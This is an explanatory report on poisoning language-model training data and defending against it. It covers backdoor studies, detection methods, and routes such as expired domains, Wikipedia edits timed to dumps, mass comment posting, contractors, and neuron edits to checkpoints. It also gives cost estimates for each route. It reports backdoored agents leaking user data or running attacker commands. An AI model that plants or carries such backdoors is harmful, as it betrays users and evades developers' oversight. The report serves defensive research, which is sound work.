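cos(g_s, g_p) = (g_s · g_p) / (|g_s| |g_p|).

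A value of 1 means that both texts move the parameters in the same direction, so a model trained only on the second text still learns something about the first.

The researchers added this text to the training data of new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which trained on 5 or 10 billion tokens. In one set of tests, they poisoned 0.003% of the data, or about 150,000 tokens in a corpus of 5 billion. The researchers counted a response token as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely predictions after the secret prompt, which happens by chance about once in 2,500 tries. The largest model did so well on four secrets that a clean model would have less than a 1 in 10⁵⁴ chance of matching it.

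This is very strong evidence that the models learned something, but it is a weaker result than a working backdoor, because a token among the top 20 isn't necessarily the one the model writes. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knows the developer's tokenizer and can train a similar model to calculate the gradients, and they left post-training for later work. Graf and colleagues cite the study as evidence that malicious behaviour can emerge from benign-looking data, but the poisoned text in the study did not look at all benign.

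Nobody has yet planted a backdoor in pretraining with a few hundred documents that an informed reader would consider harmless.

An attacker might make poison harder to detect by dividing it between stages of training. Pretraining documents could describe a fictional agent in detail, including whom it serves and how it behaves. The fine-tuning data would then need only a few hints of this character. A reviewer of the pretraining data would see a story, and a reviewer of the fine-tuning data would see some unremarkable examples. The hints would affect the model only because it had already learned about the character in pretraining.

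No experiment supports this argument. A direct test would measure how much fine-tuning poison an attack needs with and without the earlier documents, and check whether reviewers find the smaller amount harder to spot. If the argument is right, the earlier documents would also affect the judges, since developers often build safety classifiers from the same pretrained models.

### Outliers among internal representations

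A language model converts each text it processes into long lists of numbers. Texts with similar content usually get similar numbers, so a defender can look for documents whose numbers are far from the rest. This could reveal poisoned documents with an unusual meaning even if their wording is normal.

One family of methods looks for the direction in which the points vary most, on the theory that a group of poisoned examples stretches the data that way. Suppose clean points have a variance of 1 in some direction, and a share ε of the data is poisoned and shifted by δ standard deviations. The variance becomes

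1 + ε(1 − ε)δ².

If 10% of a dataset's documents are poisoned and those documents are shifted by 5 standard deviations, the variance rises from 1 to 3.25, which is easy to see. If one document in 40 million is poisoned, even a shift of 10 standard deviations adds only 0.0000025 to the variance. Any ordinary topic on the web would add far more. Methods that score each point separately avoid this problem, but they also flag every unusual page that isn't poisoned.

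After Draganov and colleagues applied four outlier methods to their data, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the researchers' standard datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples and so had no clean majority for the poison to stand out from.

Internal representations are more informative when they come from the backdoored model itself and the defender knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a fixed string. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the language switch.

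Other researchers have detected backdoor behavior without knowing the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of backdoored models could detect when a model was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary case, they ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. But this method works while the model is processing a triggered prompt, and it doesn't identify the documents that planted the backdoor.

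### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. They do this to improve quality, but rephrasing can also destroy a trigger even if no one has found it. To test this, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite more than 250 poisoned pages, one paragraph at a time, for each of the four attacks from Zhang and colleagues' study.

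Gibberish and its trigger survived rewriting in only 1.2% of the pages, and text that repeated the prompt survived in 1.0%. The trigger for the attack that unlocks harmful answers survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content remained in 70%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. An attacker who wanted 250 gibberish documents in the corpus would need about 21,000 to reach the rewriting step, given the 1.2% survival rate.

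Wu and colleagues used three models to paraphrase poisoned exam questions. Paraphrasing removed rare-token triggers every time and invisible characters almost every time. When the trigger was the labelling of the answer options, it always survived, and when it was AI as a topic, it survived in at least 99.6% of the examples. Models trained on the paraphrased data responded to both surviving triggers more than 99% of the time. Rewriting a text does not require removing a trigger that is part of its meaning or format.

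Paraphrasing also reduced Phantom Transfer but didn't stop it. After GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer, GPT-4.1 named the target in 8% to 60% of its own answers. Draganov and colleagues suspect that the signal lies in broad habits of wording and framing, which paraphrasing only partly changes.

### Searching for a known string

Auditing is easier when the auditor has a particular string to look for, because searching for it doesn't require judging every document. The usual tool is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All copies of a string are next to each other in the list, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. This takes about 43 steps for the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix.

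Each entry in the array needs at least 43 bits to identify a position, so the whole array takes up about 32 terabytes, but the developer has to build it only once. Infini-gram is a search engine for training corpora that uses this kind of array. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses Infini-gram to match passages in a model's output with identical passages in its training data.

With such an index, a search for the trigger would find the gibberish documents almost immediately. It might still miss a few copies, because an attacker could vary the spelling and, if the index is built on tokens, neighbouring characters could make the tokenizer split the trigger differently.

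Exact search is much less useful when the trigger is a topic or a general pattern. A search for the company name that appears in Hu and colleagues' file paths would also return every benign page that mentions the company, and a search for text about AI would return a sizeable part of the web. Paraphrasing makes this worse because it removes the rare strings that an index could have found and keeps the topics, which an index can't pick out.

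The attacker's fixed command is an exception. A model can reproduce an exact address only if it has learned it, so all of Hu and colleagues' documents contain the address, however differently they are written. If somebody catches an agent running an unknown command, searching the corpus for its address would probably find all the poisoned documents. A search would not find Bouaziz and colleagues' poison, even if the auditor knew both the secret prompt and the secret response, because neither is in the corpus.

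### Recovering the trigger from the model

An auditor who doesn't know what to search for can try to find clues in the trained model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models whose parameters are public. The method relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned text they were trained on, as AI News explains. The scanner has the model generate text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how strongly each changes the model's output and its attention, the internal process by which a model weighs earlier words. It needs no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

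The Hacker News (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that the scanner detects backdoors reliably with few false positives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in one of the harder tests, on six models that write insecure code after a trigger, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the models. The paper also warns that the method works best on fixed triggers and may miss those that vary or depend on context.

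A test on a topic-based backdoor supports the warning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that changes its behaviour when a user seems obsessed with a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set the backdoor off. It ranked second on the researchers' own score, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

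Sampling from the model may also be no better at finding poison than sampling from the corpus, because a pretrained model learns to produce each kind of text roughly as often as it appeared in training. If the match were exact, an auditor would have to generate about as many documents to find a poisoned one as they would have to read in a random sample of the corpus. Memorisation could make poison easier to find, but probably more so after fine-tuning on a small dataset with a large share of poison than after pretraining on trillions of tokens.

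A trigger recovered from the model may not match the text of the corpus either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling their trigger usually had no effect, so this varies between attacks. Where several words work, the scanner could return one that the attacker never used. That word would be good evidence that the model has a backdoor, but searching the corpus for it might find no poisoned documents.

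## How poisoned documents get into training corpora

Anyone can publish a poisoned page on their own website, but they can't be sure that a crawler will collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to remove this uncertainty. Other attackers might accept the uncertainty and post in many places, or supply the data themselves. On most of these routes, the document's provenance record, which covers its source and history, would be accurate and look ordinary, so an auditor who can't recognise poison by reading it probably couldn't recognise it from the record either.

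### Web addresses whose content changes

The publishers of many image datasets release only a list of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy or copyright prevent them from distributing the images. Anyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy an expired name and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different content at the same address.

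At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent less than $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the researchers studied. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 41,000 images. New datasets are vulnerable too, because they take so long to compile. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought the domains of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

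Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned only an error message. To measure the possible effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. Because they tested only one dataset size, the result doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned images mattered.

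They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In one older dataset, they searched for domains that had changed both their owner and their images, and found a single case, a speculator showing advertisements. Changed images alone are weak evidence of an attack, because about three quarters of the domains in LAION-400M had at least one image that no longer matched the original.

The provenance record of a poisoned image would contain the correct web address and caption. To notice the attack, an auditor would also need the domain's ownership history or a digital fingerprint of the original file. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, publishers added these fingerprints to six datasets, and the most popular download program can now check them. Three datasets released after the warning had no fingerprints.

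Text corpora from Common Crawl don't have this weakness, because Common Crawl stores the text of each page and everyone downloads the same copy. But an attacker could buy an expired domain before the crawl. The stored copy would then contain the attacker's text, and the record would show a domain that had existed for years.

### Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site, so developers use the complete copies it publishes, called dumps. Volunteers undo about half of all bad edits to the English edition within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in a dump. But if the article is copied before volunteers undo the edit, the edit stays in that dump permanently.

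An attacker can improve the odds that a malicious Wikipedia edit ends up in a dump by timing it. Copying the articles takes nearly a day and follows a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when a particular article would be copied. An edit fails if it comes after the article has been copied, or so early that a volunteer undoes it first. The researchers made no edits themselves, but they estimated from 18 months of public edit histories that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the dump.

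They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found that 22 were easier to poison than English, with estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

The 6.5% is a share of articles, so researchers who multiply it by Wikipedia's share of a corpus's tokens assume that the attacker replaces whole articles of average length. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this share in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts.

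That limitation is less reassuring if 250 documents are enough. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 pool, or about 6.7 million articles. Poisoning 6.5% of them would require getting about 430,000 bad edits into the dump. Bans could easily prevent that and still let a few hundred through.

The record would correctly name an official Wikipedia dump and its date. Wikipedia's edit history is more useful because it would show that someone added the text shortly before the article was copied and that someone else soon removed it. An auditor could find this if the record identified the exact version of each article. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to how Wikipedia makes its dumps.

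### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied a route that covers far more of the web: the comment sections under articles and blog posts. Someone who posts comments automatically doesn't need to know which pages a developer will use, provided that enough of them end up in the corpus. To estimate how many would, the researchers developed a method called HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities:

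P(included) = P(the page has comments) × P(the comment is in the extracted text) × P(the page passes the filters).

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4%. In the filtering test described earlier, text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13%.

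Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 documents. But an attacker would have to comment on every page in Common Crawl that has a comment section to reach that much of the corpus, and a real attacker would reach much less.

The researchers did not post anything on live sites, so their estimate does not account for spam filters or moderators. It also assumes that the crawler visits the page after the comment appears. They tested posting on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and found that the default settings allowed automated comments without an account. Many site owners are stricter, and fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account.

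Advertisements turned out to be useless for getting poisoned text into training corpora. An advertiser can put text on thousands of pages without asking each owner, but browsers normally load ads separately from the page. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in saved pages and found no text ads. When they loaded 10,000 pages in full, with ads, only 5.6% of the slots contained text that a crawler could collect, and none of that text came from an advertiser.

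Comments are the hardest case for any system that decides whether to trust a document by its source. The provenance record would show the page's address, the site and the crawl date. The site might belong to a newspaper that has published accurate articles for decades, but the newspaper didn't write the comment. If the developer trusts the site, poisoned comments get into the corpus along with the articles, and blocking the site would exclude both.

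A more detailed record could separate the article from the comments and give a date and author for each. The original page often contains this information, but current pipelines don't use it because they extract the text and then judge the document as a whole.

### How many pages an attacker would have to plant

The table divides 250 by p, each attempt's chance of inclusion, for the two routes with measured probabilities.

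| Attempt | Chance of inclusion | Attempts needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Well-timed edit to English Wikipedia | 6.5% | about 3,800 |
| Comment that is already on a page in the crawl | 4.0% | about 6,300 |
| Attempt to comment on a random page in the crawl | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
| The same, if only pages that require no account accept it | 0.03% | about 820,000 |

The Wikipedia estimate covers only inclusion in the dump, and later filtering could raise the number of edits needed. The last row assumes that pages open to anonymous comments pass the filters as often as other pages with comments.

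Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try to comment on between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Most of those attempts would fail because the pages have no comment section. An attacker who checked for one first would need to place only about 6,300 comments, if the sites left the comments up.

On average, 6,300 comments would put 250 poisoned pages in the corpus. For a 95% chance of at least 250, the attacker would need about 7,000, assuming each comment survives independently of the others. If the comments are all alike, one new filter could remove them all.

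A more serious problem is that the comments were much shorter than the gibberish documents Souly and colleagues used, averaging about 50 tokens compared with 1,680. If an attack depends on the amount of poisoned text, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match 250 gibberish documents, and would have to place about 210,000. Gibberish would probably also fail the quality filters more often. The 6,300 figure is therefore best read as a lower estimate for this kind of backdoor.

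Graf and colleagues' training runs give a more direct estimate for comments that favour one company over another. They trained their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 52 billion tokens. When 0.001% of these tokens were poisoned, equivalent to about 10,000 comments, the model chose the favoured company 11 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference was about 2 points. An attacker would have to place about 260,000 comments to get 10,000 into the corpus, which is a lot of work for such a small effect.

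### Contractors, public datasets and insiders

Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who compile, host and download datasets are honest. An attacker among those people would have a much easier task. If the attacker is a contractor whose entire delivery the developer accepts, nearly all of the attacker's examples enter the corpus, so the attacker needs to write little more than the number the attack requires.

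A post-training dataset can be easier to poison than a pretraining corpus, even though it is smaller and its developer knows more about where it came from. Hu and colleagues, however, describe post-training data as usually privately curated and safe, in contrast to the public web, and private curation does keep strangers out.

A contractor who supplies fine-tuning data may need only a few poisoned examples, since some fine-tuning attacks have worked with 100 or fewer. The contractor can also match the developer's format exactly, whereas someone who posts poisoned documents on the web has to guess it. Post-training comes last, so less clean training follows that might weaken the backdoor.

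The datasets can be very small. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, used about 15,000 tasks for fine-tuning and only 100 to 200 different tasks for reinforcement learning. A reviewer could read 200 task descriptions in a day, but a reinforcement-learning task normally also includes a program that scores the agent's work, and reading only the descriptions would not reveal a change to that program.

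A small dataset does help the auditor, because a random sample is much more likely to include some of the poison. If 100 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 were poisoned, an auditor would have to read about 68,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reading them at a minute each would take a little over half a working year, compared with about 1,000 person-years for the pretraining corpus in the earlier example. The auditor would still have to recognise the poison, and a contractor who knows what clean examples look like can make that difficult.

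Public datasets let an attacker supply training data without a contract, as in Wu and colleagues' BenchDoor attack. The developer's record would correctly give the dataset's name, version and publisher. It might even include benchmark results showing that the data improved the model.

An outsider can poison even the data that a developer makes in-house. Developers often train an agent on recordings of a more capable agent browsing websites and using tools. An attacker can put instructions on a web page that the more capable agent is likely to visit. If that agent follows them, the recording becomes a poisoned example, and the provenance record shows only that the developer's own system produced it.

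*Malice in Agentland* (2026) reports that three attacks worked: this one, poisoned fine-tuning data, and base models that already contained a backdoor. A small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. Four models designed to detect harmful behaviour failed to stop it, as did a defence that examines the agent's parameters.

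An employee with access to the stored data could add documents after all the filters have run. If the developer recorded each document's provenance at collection, the added documents would be missing from that record, and comparing it with the final dataset would expose them. An employee who can also edit the record could hide them.

### Downloaded models

Many developers download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, and fine-tune it instead of pretraining their own model. A backdoor in the checkpoint can remain in the finished model even if every document the developer adds is clean. In *Trained to betray*, an analysis of attacks on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's computer.

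The checkpoint's original training data may not contain any poison either. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that someone can plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the researchers chose neurons that rarely activate and changed them to recognise a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. This required no training, and the edited model behaved normally in standard safety tests.

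An attacker needs a way to change the stored parameters, such as a stolen account or a compromised storage system. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. If someone did, an auditor could examine every document in the corpus, and even replay the training, without finding anything wrong with the data. The evidence would be in the checkpoint, and detecting it reliably requires comparing the checkpoint with the original parameters. A model's provenance record therefore has to cover the parameters as well as the data.

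*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists software packages and prompt templates among the things an attacker could tamper with. A malicious package could make an agent run harmful code even if the model and its training data were clean, so a corpus audit would not reveal it.

### Public campaigns to poison crawlers

Most of the attacks above are known only from research, but some people have openly tried to poison AI training data in 2026. One project, Poison Fountain, launched in January. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, it gives website owners links to poisoned data that they can hide in their pages for AI crawlers to find. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, the organisers say they regard machine intelligence as a threat to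 humanity and want to damage it. An anonymous participant told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

Landymore wrote that it was not yet clear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. An endless supply of poisoned data isn't evidence that any developer has trained on it, or that it has made a model worse.

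Unlike the experiments with 250 documents, the Poison Fountain campaign also aims to make models worse at programming in general. Its buggy code, unlike a rare trigger, has to compete with all the working code in the corpus, so the share of bad data may matter much more. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August, describes a wider movement that similarly aims to feed future models so much bad information that they become less useful.

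AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had 46,000 followers by August. Misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This shows that false posts can mislead an AI product, but it isn't evidence of poisoned training, because search summaries normally draw on pages retrieved at the time of the search.

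If material from Poison Fountain entered a corpus, its provenance record would depend on how website owners had used it. If a crawler had followed links to the project's own servers, many documents would share one unfamiliar source, and a developer could remove them together. If owners had copied the material onto their own sites, each document would come from a different established domain. The ownership history of these domains would show nothing unusual, because the existing owners would have planted the poison themselves.

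## What source records and source rules can prevent

Provenance controls work less well when an attacker can easily get a harmless-looking source. Buying a domain leaves a record, but source records list a comment only under the name of the site that hosts it.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. If a dataset's publisher releases the hashes, anyone who downloads the data later can recompute them and discard files that no longer match. A digital signature on the list of hashes shows that the list came from the publisher.

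Checking each downloaded image against a hash recorded when the dataset was compiled stops split-view poisoning, because an attacker can change the image at an old address but can't make the new image match the recorded hash. The check also discards images with harmless changes, which are common in datasets such as LAION-400M.

At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 10 billion documents take up only 320 gigabytes. A developer can also combine them by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Adding, removing or altering any document changes that final hash. If the developer deposits it with an outsider, an employee who later adds documents can't hide the change by editing the internal record.

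*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes VAMP, a system that applies the same idea to the datasets, the training software and the model. It extends an earlier system for authenticating images, video and audio. Its manifests need to cover the software because a developer's own cleaning changes every document. Text extracted from a web page no longer matches the hash of the page, so a complete record needs hashes of each step's input and output, and the version of the program that ran it. A signed hash of the finished model lets anyone who downloads it confirm that nobody has edited its parameters since the publisher signed it.

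A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the file was clean at that time. If a page contains a poisoned comment when the crawler visits, the stored copy still gets a valid hash. The same is true of an official Wikipedia dump that contains a bad edit, or a contractor's file that contains a poisoned example.

### Admission rules and their cost

A developer can restrict which sources enter the corpus to keep poison out from the start. Hu and colleagues list two such measures: preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. The strictest rule would admit only vetted sources, which would exclude most of the web.

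According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in the Olmo 3 pool and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open corpora. Excluding it would shrink the Olmo 3 pool from 9.97 billion documents to about 300 million. The training mix would lose a smaller share of its tokens, falling from 5.93 trillion to about 1.5 trillion, because web text makes up only about three quarters of it. The remaining data would include Wikipedia and public code, which attackers can also reach.

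Narrower rules remove much less data. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging or down-weighting pages that let people post without an account. By their count, such pages make up less than 1% of the crawl, so even removing them all would lose little data. They also suggest changing the software that extracts text from web pages so that it strips out comments or filters them separately. The developer would then keep the article even if its comments are removed.

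Stripping user comments is probably the best defence against poisoned text posted in them, but the software has to recognise the comments. It would also be hard to apply to forums and question-and-answer sites, where user posts are the main content, because removing all user-written text would lose those sites entirely.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added user content as higher risk. This can't help when the crawler visits a page for the first time. A similar rule for Wikipedia could use the edit history to admit only article versions that had stood for at least a day. An attacker would then gain nothing from timing an edit just before the dump, but about a tenth of bad edits survive longer than a day.

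If a list of trusted domains contains only names, a domain stays on the list after an attacker buys it, so the developer also has to check ownership. The developer could keep pages that the crawler stored before a sale and review or drop later ones. Most sales are harmless, so dropping the later pages would also remove some clean text.

### Caps on each source

A cap limits how many documents a corpus can contain from any one source. If the cap is c, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents has to control at least 250/c sources, or 50 sources when the cap is 5.

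A cap that low would also remove most of the corpus. If the example corpus of 10 billion documents came from 50 million domains, a cap of 5 documents per domain would leave at most 250 million documents. The table shows the trade-off for several caps, assuming a new domain costs $10 a year.

| Documents allowed per domain | Most of the corpus that could remain | Domains the attacker needs for 250 documents | Cost of those domains per year |
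|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 250 | $2,500 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 50 | $500 |
| 20 | 10% | 13 | $130 |
| 100 | 50% | 3 | $30 |

Every cap in the table either removes too much of the developer's data or adds too little to the attacker's costs. A developer could instead apply a low cap only to new or unfamiliar domains. This would keep most of the data, but attackers could buy expired domains with a long history.

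Comments make per-website caps even less effective, because an attacker can post one comment on each of several thousand websites without exceeding the cap on any of them or buying a domain.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one source. Many blogging platforms give each user a free subdomain. If the cap applies to the whole platform, thousands of unrelated bloggers share five places. If it applies to each subdomain, an attacker can create as many sources as they like.

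### Looking up known sources

When investigators already know which domains are bad, they can easily find those domains' pages in a corpus. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier.

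The network's site makes its pages easy to collect by giving crawlers a directory of links. By contrast, many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media under other names, load their text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive holds only empty copies of them. Glassbridge's press releases don't depend on the script and were archived normally.

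A page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data. DFRLab tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base by giving it the opening sentence of known articles and checking whether it completed the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that being archived doesn't guarantee inclusion in training. However, the test can't show that Meta left the articles out, because models can't reproduce much of the text they train on. DFRLab couldn't test most of the Pravda pages because they are newer than the model.

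Propaganda, like Poison Fountain's buggy code, has to compete with everything else in the corpus on the same topics. DFRLab cites the experiments with 250 documents as a reason for concern, but that number does not apply to propaganda, so 40,000 pages are not 160 times as many as an attacker needs.

In a separate project, *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains that he associated with the Pravda network. The search took 1,482 processor-hours, or about one per 20 million documents, which would cost about $74 at an assumed 5 cents an hour. Having gpt-6-luna read the same number of documents would cost about $2.2 million at the price and average length used earlier.

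Brandizzi found almost 2 million matching documents for 2024, but after comparing their texts with typical propaganda claims, he judged only about 2.68% to be hardcore propaganda. His list may have been too broad. About a third of the matches were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have ordinary newspapers called Pravda ("truth"). If the list is wrong, a lookup can process billions of documents without a technical error and still return mostly pages that aren't propaganda.

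He also searched Nemotron, a filtered training dataset from NVIDIA. The part labelled low quality contained 6,920 matching documents, or 2 per million, while the part labelled high quality contained 21,998, or 30 per million. These counts show that a quality score is a poor substitute for a source check, because a well-written page scores well whoever publishes it. They include all pages from the listed domains, so they don't measure how much propaganda passed the filters.

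The lookups took little work because other people had already identified the domains. Brandizzi built his list from the work of DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future. An attacker's domain can't be looked up until someone has identified it, and the 250 documents in a new attack could come from domains that aren't on any list.

### From one document to the rest

An auditor who has confirmed one poisoned document can use its provenance record to find others. The auditor can pull everything else from the same domain, then look for domains with the same owner, server or page design. If a contractor supplied the document, the auditor can pull all of that contractor's deliveries.

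This greatly reduces how much poison a content check has to catch by itself. Suppose each source holds m poisoned documents, the check catches each one independently with probability r, and the auditor removes a whole source after confirming one of them. Then

share of bad sources removed = 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ.

If detected documents aren't traced to their domains, a check needs more than 60% recall to leave fewer than 100 of 250 poisoned documents. Tracing lowers the required recall to about 17% if the poison is spread over 50 domains with five documents each, and to about 4% if it is spread over ten domains with 25 each. If all 250 documents are on one domain, a check with 1.2% recall has a 95% chance of exposing the whole attack.

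An attacker can avoid this by using many sources, and a cap forces them to do so. Caps therefore make an attack harder, but they also make each confirmed document less useful for finding the rest. At the extreme, an attacker posts one comment on each of 250 websites, and tracing becomes almost useless. The source record for a comment might lead to a newspaper with thousands of clean articles, and the commenter's name, if the page gave one, was probably lost in text extraction.

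Source records can also help an auditor decide which flags to check first. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a single flagged page is weak evidence of poisoning. If errors were independent, a check would be very unlikely to flag all five pages of a five-page domain by mistake. But errors are often correlated, because pages on one site share the same layout and formatting faults. An auditor still has to confirm that a document is poisoned before removing its source. If developers removed sources based on flags alone, a check that wrongly flagged 10 million documents would cause them to delete almost every large website.

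### Training without one source

An auditor can also look for a harmful source by measuring its effect on the model. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed grouping training data by origin and comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained without a particular group. If the model does better without the group, the group is suspect. Testing groups takes far fewer training runs than testing each data point separately. They developed the method for settings such as sensor networks, where a compromised device may send many bad readings.

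Testing groups of domains this way still takes too many training runs for a language model. Training requires roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens needs about 2.5 × 10²³ calculations. A processor that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would take about 173,000 hours, which costs about $350,000 at $2 an hour. Testing 1,000 groups would cost about $350 million, and if there were 50 million domains, each group would still contain 50,000. Using smaller models would cut the cost, but the auditor would have to assume that they respond to the poison in the same way as the full-size model.

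The test would probably miss a backdoor anyway, because it compares performance on ordinary inputs. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, slightly above the clean model's 58.3%. The poisoned datasets in Wu and colleagues' BenchDoor attack would do even better on this test, because they are designed to raise benchmark scores.

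An auditor who knew the trigger and retrained the model without each source in turn could still wrongly clear them all. Suppose an attacker plants 50 poisoned documents in each of ten sources. Removing any one source leaves 450 of the 500, which is more than the gibberish backdoor needed. The model would respond to the trigger in every test, so no single source would appear responsible.

### Many models that vote

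A developer can limit the damage from poison without identifying it by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a mathematical guarantee for classifiers built this way. A hash of each training example assigns it to one of k parts. The developer trains one model on each part and uses the answer with the most votes.

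An added example can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. Ignoring ties, the answer therefore can't change as long as

number of poisoned examples ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2.

Tolerating 250 poisoned documents requires a gap of about 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 500 models even if they all agree. If 60% vote for the winner and 40% for the runner-up, the developer needs 2,500. Altering an existing document counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version may appear in another.

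The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, but each model trains on less data. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The number tolerated is how many images could be added or removed while at least half of the test images still had a guaranteed correct answer.

| Images | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
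|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

Using more models strengthened the guarantee on the easy task but weakened it on the harder ones, where models trained on so few images made too many different mistakes to produce a large majority.

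Splitting the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix among 500 models would leave each with about 12 billion. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 600 million parameters. The developer would have 500 small models instead of one large one and would have to run all 500 for every answer.

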